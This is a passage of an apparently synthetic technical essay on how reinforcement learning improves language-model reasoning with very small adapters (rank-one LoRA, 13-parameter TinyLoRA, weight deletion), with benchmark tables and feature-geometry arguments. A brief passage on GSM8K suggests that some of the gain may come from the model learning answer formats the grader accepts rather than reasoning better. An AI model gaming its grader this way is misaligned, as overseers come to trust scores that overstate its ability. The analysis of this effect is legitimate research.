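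The adapter had to cover the MLP matrices, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and it needed enough capacity for the data. In one SFT comparison, a rank-256 adapter on only the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on only the MLP matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse in RL on MATH. In SFT on large datasets, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, but in RL even rank one provided enough capacity.

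### How many bits a reward can carry

Thinking Machines had expected this result from an argument about information. In the simplest form of RL for language models, each answer contributes an update

G = S × Adv

where S is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the group's average. S can have billions of entries, but it depends only on the model and the text that the model wrote. The grader's verdict enters only through the single number Adv. What the update reveals about the reward function R therefore can't exceed the information in Adv:

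I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much G reveals about R, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how uncertain its value was beforehand. When the reward marks an answer only as right or wrong, this entropy is about one bit per answer.

In the MATH experiment, training used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Each answer's reward supplied at most one bit, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. Text typically carries around one bit per token for a language model, so an SFT example of 1,000 tokens could supply about 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for an RL answer of the same length.

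The figure of 320,000 is an upper limit, and probably a loose one. If the model gets a problem right with probability p, the reward for one answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.81 at p = 0.25, and 0.29 at p = 0.95. A model that never gets a problem right learns nothing from it. Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, since other kinds of RL could learn more from each attempt.

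The argument makes the success of rank-one adapters unsurprising but doesn't guarantee it. The attention-only adapters suggest that an adapter can have ample capacity and still be unable to make the right change.

### From LoRA to 13 numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't get much smaller than this, because even at rank one it needs a full-length row and column for every matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gets around that limit with TinyLoRA, which builds most of the adapter from the model's existing weights.

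The method begins with the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W, and keeps only its r strongest rank-one pieces. Together these pieces are UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions to which W responds most strongly, Σ holds the strengths, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes U, Σ and V and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

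W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 2, that leaves four numbers to train per weight matrix. TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random r × r matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the v's, so each weight matrix needs u trained numbers, and u can be as low as one. Finally, several weight matrices can share the same v's. If all of them do and u is one, a single number controls the whole update.

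The main experiments used r = 2 and adapted seven matrices in every layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, so 196 matrices were adapted. In the 13-number adapter, up to 16 matrices probably share each number, since 196/16 rounds up to 13. The paper's other small adapters for this model have 49, 196 and 392 numbers, which fit the same pattern. All 196 matrices change, whatever the exact grouping.

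The weights also change almost everywhere. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has a strongest piece with strength 5, output direction (0.6, 0.8) and input direction (0.8, 0.6). With r = 1 and P = 1, the fixed part of the adapter is a matrix with the rows (2.4, 1.8) and (3.2, 2.4). Setting v, the only trained number, to 0.1 changes all four weights, adding 0.24, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.24.

The 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hold about 6.5 billion weights, or roughly 500 million for each of the 13 trained parameters. Rounding to bf16 may hide some of the changes, as it does in full RL, but training only a few parameters can still alter many weights.

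### What the 13 numbers achieved

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% when GRPO trained 13 parameters, and to 95% with 120. Training even one parameter added about four points. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates at each size, averaging over three random seeds, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain SFT's lower scores.

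Thirteen bf16 numbers take up 208 bits. The run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, and passed through the data three times, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times as many. The information argument's limit was therefore far above what this improvement required.

The same paper has a second set of results that makes the GSM8K gain look smaller. Here the researchers trained on the hardest problems in a larger mathematics collection and tested on six benchmarks:

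| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 numbers trained | 196 numbers trained | All 7.6 billion trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| Olympiad | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME24 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC23 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

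The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Training 13 numbers adds 3.6 points to the higher baseline, compared with 15 points to the lower one. The 88.2% comes from an earlier paper by other researchers, so a different prompt or way of extracting answers could explain the gap. If so, some of the 15 points may have come from the model learning to present its answers in a form the grader accepted. The full fine-tuning scores also come from that earlier paper, so small differences between the columns are hard to interpret.

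On average, training an adapter of 13 numbers gave 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training one of 196 numbers gave 87%. The gap varied between tests. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 13-number adapter gained only 1.4 points, compared with 12.9 from full training. Other models needed larger adapters. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B got only 29% of its full gain with 196 numbers, and was still 4.5 points behind full training with about 100,000.

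### Why SFT needs more room

Morris and colleagues think SFT needs a larger adapter than RL because a worked solution doesn't mark which parts matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. In RL, the model sees many answers to the same problem, and features that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out.

The amount of information in the training signal may not fully explain how small an adapter can be. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a model with RL using an ordinary rank-64 adapter, then used it as a teacher. A TinyLoRA student generated its own answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. This signal is far denser than a right-or-wrong reward, yet the student's reward on mathematics was about 10% higher than that of TinyLoRA trained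 directly with RL for the same number of steps.

So a tiny adapter can learn from a dense signal, at least when it trains on the model's own text. The poor SFT results may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar text as to the number of bits. Morris and colleagues note that results could differ if SFT used the model's own outputs.

### How much the model already knew

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge to solve these problems, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. They did not test this directly, but the differences between model families fit it. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five, Llama barely improved. With 100 trained numbers in 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama got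 60%.

One possible reason is that Qwen had seen similar problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test set. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the general version and 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, all three rates were zero.

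Wu and colleagues also found that even random rewards could raise the mathematics model's MATH-500 score, but only correct rewards reliably improved its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. These results are a good reason to doubt that adjusting 13 numbers could teach a model an unfamiliar skill. They don't show that GSM8K itself had leaked, since Wu and colleagues' completion test didn't include it. They are also a weaker objection to the rank-one result, because Thinking Machines obtained it with Llama.

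The effect also seems to extend beyond mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang's compressed students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. But these experiments, too, used a Qwen model.

### When small adapters fail, and when large ones do

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that very small adapters, including rank-one LoRA, severely limit reasoning. They compared more than a dozen methods, mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained in reasoning. Full fine-tuning raised the model's average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, rank-32 LoRA raised it to 42.5%, and VeRA, which trains only scaling factors around fixed random matrices, raised it to just 40.7%.

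That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines' results, but the experiments differed in ways that could have affected the outcome. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison. There was also less to gain, because even full training added only 4.4 points. Their model was small too, and Morris and colleagues found that smaller models need larger adapters.

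Large adapters can fail too, and much more dramatically. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, changing only the rank of the LoRA adapter:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Effective rank | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 18.0 |

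The effective rank estimates how many directions the update really uses. To calculate it, take the squared strengths of the update's directions as shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equally strong directions count as 2, but if one of them has 99% of the total, they count as only 1.06. By this measure, the rank-256 adapter used the equivalent of about 18 directions, more than the rank-64 adapter that worked. Too few directions therefore can't be the whole explanation for the collapse.

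The problem must lie in how training proceeds rather than in capacity, because a rank-256 adapter can represent any update that a rank-one adapter can. Rank 64 fell to 8.7% when Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, although this also halved the number of training steps. A second random seed gave nearly the same pattern. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised rank 256 only to 6.6%.

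Thinking Machines used the same base model and saw no such collapse at rank 128. The most obvious difference is that they chose the best learning rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat kept one rate throughout and made a single pass through the data. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to the whole training setup and don't claim a universal limit on rank. In its earlier ICML abstract, *Structure Over Scale* blamed the collapse on "degenerate solutions" that earn reward without coherent reasoning, but the later version no longer emphasises this explanation.

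Kazakov and Javat argue that adapters with more built-in structure are safer. One such adapter, DoRA, trains the length and direction of a matrix's columns separately. It did not collapse, but they tested it only up to rank 64, where ordinary LoRA still worked at the same batch size. The scores also vary too much between runs to rank the successful methods. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% with three different seeds, so the 79.3% scored at rank one doesn't show that a rank-one adapter is better than full fine-tuning.

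A low rank may also help by limiting how far the model drifts from its starting behaviour. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters drifted further as the adapter's rank increased. If limiting drift does help, low-rank adapters succeed partly because they keep training stable, and their success is even weaker evidence of how the model represents what it learned.

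### Different updates, similar scores

A small update can also consist only of deleting weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) introduces Bit-Mask Tuning, which learns which weights to keep and which to set to zero in one MLP matrix per layer, the gate projection. In the largest models tested, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights matched full fine-tuning under GRPO, SFT and distillation. Under GRPO, the gap to full fine-tuning shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

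Bit-Mask Tuning deletes only a few weights, but each deletion is a large change. Setting a weight of 0.02 to zero moves it as far as 40,000 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷. Ordinary RL makes small changes to a great many weights. Yet Bit-Mask Tuning's updates were closer to those of full training than any other adapter's in the comparison, on measures such as effective rank.

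TinyLoRA is almost the reverse, with an update that has a rank of at most two in each matrix but changes nearly every weight. It also updates each matrix along its strongest directions, which ordinary RL mostly leaves alone, according to *The Path Not Taken*. Yin and colleagues found that PiSSA, an adapter that starts from these same directions, collapsed to 0.2%, which they attributed to a conflict between those directions and RL. TinyLoRA's success suggests that training in those directions can work, at least when the adapter has few trainable parameters.

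*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices alone, trained to imitate an RL-tuned model on just 100 problems. The adapters matched that model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K for four pairs of models.

These experiments show that updates with very different forms can bring a model close to the score of full fine-tuning, although they used different models and tests and so don't show that all the methods are equally good. Whether an update is sparse or dense, and whether its rank is high or low, is therefore partly the trainer's choice. If a rank-one adapter learns a task, we know that a rank-one update was enough, but not how many parts the learned behaviour has.

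### What the parameter count measures

The number of trained parameters is still informative. It limits how much anyone needs to specify to turn the base model into the RL-tuned one. Zhu, Alur and Kang use the size of an update in this sense to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Leaving out some smaller terms, the limit is the measured accuracy minus

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

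where m is the number of training problems and C is the number of bits needed to describe the update to someone who already has the base model. They had 456,285 mathematics problems. With that many, an update of 8,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A rank-one LoRA adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers takes 48 million bits, which would lower it by about 600 points and make the guarantee worthless. This is why they needed TinyLoRA.

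An update that changes more weights can take fewer bits to describe. The 13-number adapter changes billions of weights and takes 208 bits. Bit-Mask Tuning may need a much longer description even though it changes far fewer weights. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the gate projections hold about 1.8 billion weights, and specifying an arbitrary 4 million of them to delete would take about 41 million bits.

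Neither number measures how many features the behaviour uses, because a short description can draw on anything already in the base model. A prompt does this too, without changing any weights. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a five-token instruction to reason step by step takes at most 86 bits to specify, less than half the size of the 13-number adapter. The instruction can still change how a model works through an entire problem, and we can't tell from its length how many features the model uses to follow it.

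## Why a small weight change need not be a small feature change

A single weight acts on one coordinate of the activation, while a feature usually extends over all of the coordinates. Counting changed weights and counting changed features can therefore give very different answers. Write the activation that enters a weight matrix as a sum of features,

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature. If fine-tuning changes the matrix from W to W + ΔW, the output changes by

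ΔW x = f₁ ΔW d₁ + f₂ ΔW d₂ + f₃ ΔW d₃ + …

The update leaves feature i alone only if ΔW dᵢ = 0. That depends on how the whole update meets the direction dᵢ, and an update can have millions of zero entries without meeting this condition for any feature. (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions. The same reasoning applies to them, with a small group of directions in place of each d.)

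If training changes the weight in row p and column q by δ, entry p of the output changes by δ times entry q of the input x. Every feature whose direction has a non-zero entry q contributes to this change. We have no particular reason to expect exact zeros in the feature directions of the residual stream, so changing one weight slightly alters the processing of almost every feature.

Now suppose training changes a share s of the weights in a matrix of width n, at random positions, each by +δ or −δ. The length of ΔW dᵢ is then about

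δ√(sn)

for every feature. At a width of 4,096, changing all the weights gives 64δ, and changing 20% of them gives about 29δ. The sparser update affects each feature less than half as much, but it doesn't leave any of them out. Real updates aren't random and may well favour some features, but finding out which ones requires the values of the changes as well as their number.

### Two features in a plane

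The smallest example has two features in two dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and d₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Suppose a layer's input x is made up of two features with directions d₁ ≈ (0.71, 0.71) and d₂ ≈ (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition here. Let the weight matrix W be the identity, which passes x through unchanged, and suppose training adds 0.2 to its top-left weight. If feature 1 has strength 3 and feature 2 has strength 1, then x = 3d₁ + d₂, which is about (2.83, 1.41), and the update adds about 0.57 to the first entry of the output. The added vector (0.57, 0) is about 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂, so changing one weight strengthens both features by 0.4. Three quarters of the increase in feature 2 comes from feature 1.

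Strengthening feature 1 by 20% and leaving feature 2 alone requires the update 0.2d₁d₁ᵀ, a column times a row. Each entry of d₁d₁ᵀ is ½, so the update adds 0.1 to all four weights. Multiplying the update by d₁ gives 0.2d₁, and multiplying it by d₂ gives zero.

The example has four weights and four possible connections between features, since each of the two features can connect to itself and to the other. Changing one weight by 0.2 changes all four connections by 0.1, and changing one connection by 0.2 likewise changes all four weights by 0.1.

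### The three counts at a realistic width

A square matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. Adding εI, a small multiple of the identity, changes only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal. Like the diagonal update described earlier, this update is 99.98% sparse but has full rank. It also adds to every feature in proportion to that feature's strength, because εI multiplied by any dᵢ is εdᵢ.

Other updates to the same matrix combine the three counts differently:

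| Update | Weights changed | Rank | Features affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagonal weight, features spread over all coordinates | 1 | 1 | Nearly all, slightly |
| One diagonal weight, each feature on its own axis | 1 | 1 | One |
| εI | 4,096 | 4,096 | All |
| c·d₁d₁ᵀ, with no zeros in d₁ | 16.8 million | 1 | Mainly one |
| b·aᵀ, with a and b mixing many features | 16.8 million | 1 | Many |
| Random changes to every weight | 16.8 million | 4,096 | All |

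The top two rows describe the same update. Whether it affects one feature or nearly all of them depends on where the features lie, which we can't determine by measuring the update.

The rank of an update sets a minimum on the number of features it affects. If ΔW has rank r, the vectors it sends to zero form a space of n − r dimensions, and every unaffected feature must lie in that space. If the features together span the whole n-dimensional space, at least r of them must therefore change. A rank-one update can affect anywhere from one feature to a million, while a full-rank update must affect all of them. The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had over 99% of full rank, so in a matrix of this width they would typically affect more than 4,000 features. Many of those effects could be too small to matter. For example, an update made of one strong feature change plus a tiny multiple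 of the identity has full rank, but for practical purposes it changes one feature.

### What a rank-one update can mix

A rank-one update b·aᵀ adds (a·x)b to the output, where

a·x = f₁(a·d₁) + f₂(a·d₂) + f₃(a·d₃) + …

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a steering vector (a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) whose weight depends on the input. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* calls *a* the condition direction and *b* the steering direction.

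Neither a nor b has to match a feature. If a is an equal mixture of 50 perpendicular features, it responds to each with 1/√50, or about 0.14, of its full strength. If b is also an equal mixture of 50 features, this rank-one update creates 2,500 connections between features. These connections can't vary independently, because anything that triggers the update pushes the output along the same line. For example, the update can strengthen the same mixture of 50 output features for both French text and computer code, but it can't strengthen one feature for French and an unrelated one for code.

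Superposition adds some unintended mixing. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so their typical overlap is about 1/√n, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report that four families of open language models fit a theory in which squared overlaps shrink in this way as models get wider. They also give a lower limit. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

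√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.0151, barely below 1/64. No arrangement can therefore avoid overlaps of roughly this size.

Overlaps of 1/64 can add up to a substantial response because many features are active at once. Suppose the vector a points exactly along a feature for French text, and a token contains 300 other features of equal strength and no French. If their overlaps with a have random signs, they typically add up to √300/64, or about 0.27, in magnitude. The update would then respond to this token about a quarter as strongly as to French, with either sign. TopKLoRA reduces such responses by setting negative values to zero and keeping only the k strongest, but an ordinary LoRA adapter has no such filter.

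A better choice of a can remove the interference between two features. If d₁ and d₂ overlap by ρ, the vector

a = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

responds fully to d₁ and not at all to d₂. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a map of this form and proves that it must amplify some inputs by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is a factor of 2.3 when the overlap is 0.9.

With more features than dimensions, this trick usually fails. The vector a would have to be perpendicular to every feature except d₁, but if those other features span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. No update to a single matrix can then affect exactly one feature, so any count of affected features needs a threshold for how large an effect must be to be included.

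### What low rank does guarantee

A rank-r adapter can change the output of its weight matrix only along r fixed directions. Its matrix A reduces each activation to r numbers, and B uses those numbers to combine the directions. With rank one and a width of 4,096, the adapter reduces each token's activation x to a single number, a·x, so two tokens with the same a·x get the same change, however different they are otherwise. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found something close to this in trained adapters, where the vectors that a single-layer adapter added to two unrelated passages nearly all lay along one line.

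This limit applies per matrix and per token. Rank-one adapters on the 196 matrices that Morris and colleagues adapted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would pass on 196 numbers per token, or 196,000 over a 1,000-token answer. That still limits what the adapters can do directly, but the limit is loose enough to allow a complicated behaviour.

### How one direction becomes many

The rest of the model then processes the change, mostly nonlinearly. Suppose two neurons each take one entry of a two-dimensional activation and replace negative values with zero. One token has the activation (1, −1) and another has (−1, 1), and an earlier adapter adds (0.5, 0.5) to both. The neurons' output goes from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) for the first token and from (0, 1) to (0, 1.5) for the second. The adapter changed both activations in the same direction, but the resulting changes in output are perpendicular. With thousands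 of neurons, the same shift can produce a different change for every token.

Normalisation has a similar effect. A transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. Adding a vector changes the activation's length, so the rescaling slightly alters every other component. This part of the change lies along the original activation, so it differs from token to token.

Attention spreads the change further. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can see. Moving a tenth of the total attention weight from one token to another changes the output by a tenth of the difference between their vectors, and the direction of that difference depends on the text. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) therefore limits its analysis to the attention weights, and notes that later parts of the model may amplify, suppress or cancel a change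 in one head.

Meral and colleagues show how much a very simple change can do. They studied diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They froze the pre-RL model and added fixed vectors to the outputs of its blocks, fitting them to make its predictions match those of an RL-tuned version. The vectors depended on the block and the stage of generation, among other settings, but were the same for every prompt and for every token of a given type. This is more restrictive than a rank-one adapter, whose strength can vary with the input.

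The fixed vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gain from RL in six image models. One of the rewards was for correctly drawing the words that a prompt asks for. A fixed vector can't contain those words, so the frozen model must have combined the vector with what it already computed from the prompt. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to the text tokens' keys and values from the unsteered model instead, most of the gain disappeared for both the fixed vectors and the RL-tuned models. One fixed vector per location can therefore have different effects on different prompts, though language models may behave differently.

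### Can the activation change exceed the adapter's rank?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* defines an adapter's contribution as BAx (up to a scaling constant) and states that its effective rank "may be substantially larger than r". This is impossible at a single matrix, because every vector BAx is a combination of the r columns of B. The changes therefore span at most r dimensions, however many different tokens the adapter processes.

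But the experiment ran the base model and the adapted model on the same text and measured the difference between their residual streams after whole layers. The reported 4,472,832 trained parameters at rank 4 exactly match adapters on four attention matrices in each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. By layer 38, the difference between the streams includes the contributions of about 150 adapters and the effects of attention, normalisation and the MLPs on those contributions, so its rank can be above 4. The statement therefore holds for the difference the paper measured, but not for the formula it gives.

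The paper's evidence for a high rank is weak. It reports that the change varied in every coordinate of the stream and infers that the change was not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. But a change along a single direction with no zero entries would also vary in every coordinate. Counting the large singular values of the collected changes would show whether the rank is high.

A related problem affects the paper's claim that the adapters' features are new. The paper trained SAEs on the adapters' changes and compared each resulting direction with the most similar of 16,384 base-model features. The best matches had an average overlap of 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above the random value of about zero. Zero is the expected overlap for one random pair, but the paper used the largest of 16,384 overlaps. In 3,584 dimensions, a typical random overlap is about 0.017 and the largest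 of 16,384 is about 0.067, so the measured value is roughly what chance alone would produce. The adapters may have added new directions, or many of the SAEs' directions may have stayed close to their random starting points. Neither possibility explains a learned behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts.

### Rotating the weights without changing the model

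The positions of changed weights can identify features only if they stay the same when the model is rewritten in different coordinates. Zhu and colleagues tested whether they do in the rotation experiment mentioned earlier. In an attention head, the value matrix produces an internal vector that the output matrix takes as input. Rotating that vector in the value matrix and undoing the rotation in the output matrix leaves the head's result exactly the same.

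They applied such a rotation to layer 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 20 they combined it with a reordering of the attention heads, which doesn't affect the output either. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap was no higher than chance in layers 20 and 25. It stayed high in the untouched layers, and in every layer of a second ordinary run.

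The rotated layers still computed the same function from the same features in the residual stream, but training changed weights in different positions. A rotation can also change the number of weights that an update modifies. After a typical rotation, a change to one weight in the value matrix becomes a change to as many weights as the head has internal dimensions, with the same effect on the model. Update sparsity therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

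Zhu and colleagues take the rotation result as support for their second gate, model geometry, but rotation leaves much of that geometry intact. It preserves the strengths of each matrix's principal directions and changes only how those directions align with the coordinate axes and which entries are small. A more direct test of their theory would be to rotate the learned update back and check whether it still avoids the principal directions.

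The rotated model may also have learned a slightly different update, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Each pair started out computing the same function, but one model's query and key matrices were rotated. With plain gradient descent, the two models remained equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they stopped being equivalent at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices, which rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56%.

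LoRA adapters have the same symmetry, and Singh found that Adam again separated two equivalent copies at the first update, although their losses stayed close. The effect may matter less in ordinary fine-tuning. When Singh fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 in this way, averaging their weights did not reduce performance.

### One feature, millions of weights

An edit that targets a single feature can require a dense update. The only linear update that strengthens d₁ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged is c·d₁d₁ᵀ. If d₁ has no zero entries, this update changes every weight in the matrix.

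Concept erasure is a practical example. It removes a concept, such as the grammatical gender of a word, from a model's activations. In the simplest version, one finds the concept's direction v and subtracts that component from each activation. To build this into the matrix W that produces the activation, one replaces it with

W − v(vᵀW)

which is a rank-one update. At a width of 4,096, a typical entry of v is about 1/64, so a typical change is around 1.6% of a typical weight's size. That is about four times the threshold of 1/256 that Miahi and Belilovsky give for a visible change in bf16. Most of the 16.8 million weights would therefore change visibly, a larger share than in any of the RL-tuned models in the earlier counts.

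The edit hardly affects most other features. According to *Hidden not Deleted*, a feature that overlaps the removed direction by ρ keeps √(1 − ρ²) of its length. A feature with a typical overlap of 1/64 loses about 0.01% of its length, but one with an overlap of 0.5 loses 13%.

*LEACE* (2023) derives a more careful edit that makes a concept undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, this edit also removes information along only one direction. *MANCE* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept if activations vary differently when the concept is present than when it is absent. So even a correctly targeted edit to one direction may not remove everything the model represents about a concept.

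### When positions do have meaning

The argument so far depends on coordinates having no special meaning, but in some parts of a model they have one. For example, each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token, so a list of changed rows identifies particular tokens. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that the rows of tokens absent from a training batch get no gradient.

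An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neurons a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that behaviours can be sparse when described in terms of MLP neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in simple sentences. The model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb when about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, took their usual values and all others were fixed at their averages. Circuits described in the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged axes, had to be about 100 times larger.

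An RL update confined to 200 such neurons could be both sparse and readable. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million, or 0.03% of the model's weights. But RL changes weights in nearly every matrix. If 20% of a matrix's weights change at random positions, about 820 of a neuron's 4,096 incoming weights change. The chance that none change is 0.8⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1 in 10³⁹⁷.

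The real weight changes are less randomly placed than that, because Zhu and colleagues found that changes in the attention matrices form stripes. But in the value and output matrices, the stripes follow the heads' internal coordinates. The rotation experiment changed those coordinates without affecting the function, so we can't identify meaningful units from those stripes alone.

The optimizer's behaviour does depend on the choice of coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains models less well after a random rotation of their parameters. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces unusually large activations in transformers to the way Adam tracks gradients separately for each coordinate. The axes of the residual stream are therefore not completely interchangeable in a trained model, even though the architecture does not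 distinguish between them.

Some weights are much more useful for learning than others. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) measured how sensitive Qwen3-1.7B-Base's own answers were to each weight before RL. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse.

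This is good evidence that positions matter, but Zhang and colleagues' method selects weights without using the reward. With the same model and prompts, it would pick the same weights whether the reward favoured correct or wrong answers. The selected positions therefore show where the model is easy to change, but they can't show what RL then taught it. Zhang and colleagues also note that other small sets of weights might work as well.

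Changing few weights would mean changing few features if the features lay along the coordinate axes of a weight matrix's input and output spaces and the changes fell on only a few of those axes. Researchers usually interpret an update by looking at its directions instead. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest singular directions of a weight update and monitors how closely a model's activations align with them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar analysis to CLIP, a model that links images with text, after fine-tuning it on photographs of flowers. The strongest directions in the update matched concepts such as "alpine flowers".

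## What very small updates contain

Rank-one adapters and steering vectors are small enough for researchers to examine one direction at a time. Several groups have done this and learned a lot about what these updates respond to and how they change a model's output. In most cases, though, a single trained direction did not correspond to a single readable feature.

An intervention is simple if it takes few numbers to specify, especially if it does the same thing to every input. It is readable if a person can describe what triggers it and what it changes. A steering vector is very simple, but it can mix many features. Suppose a model has directions d₁ for showing its working, d₂ for putting the answer in a box, and d₃ for writing code comments. The vector 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ encourages all three behaviours. If all three raise the reward, nothing in RL would separate them.

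Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found this kind of mixture in vectors they computed rather than trained. They subtracted a model's average activation on safe answers from its average on very unsafe ones, which should give a vector for unsafe behaviour. They then trained a small SAE on the differences between individual pairs of activations. Some of the SAE's directions related to refusing requests, and removing them from the unsafe vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They also had to filter the SAE's output, since some directions may capture only a slight shift in tone, or noise.

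### One number from each matrix

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* describes an adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, trained by SFT on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter covers three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers. Because of the rank-one bottleneck, each of these 448 matrices contributes one number per token. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights, and it recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning on the same data:

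| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
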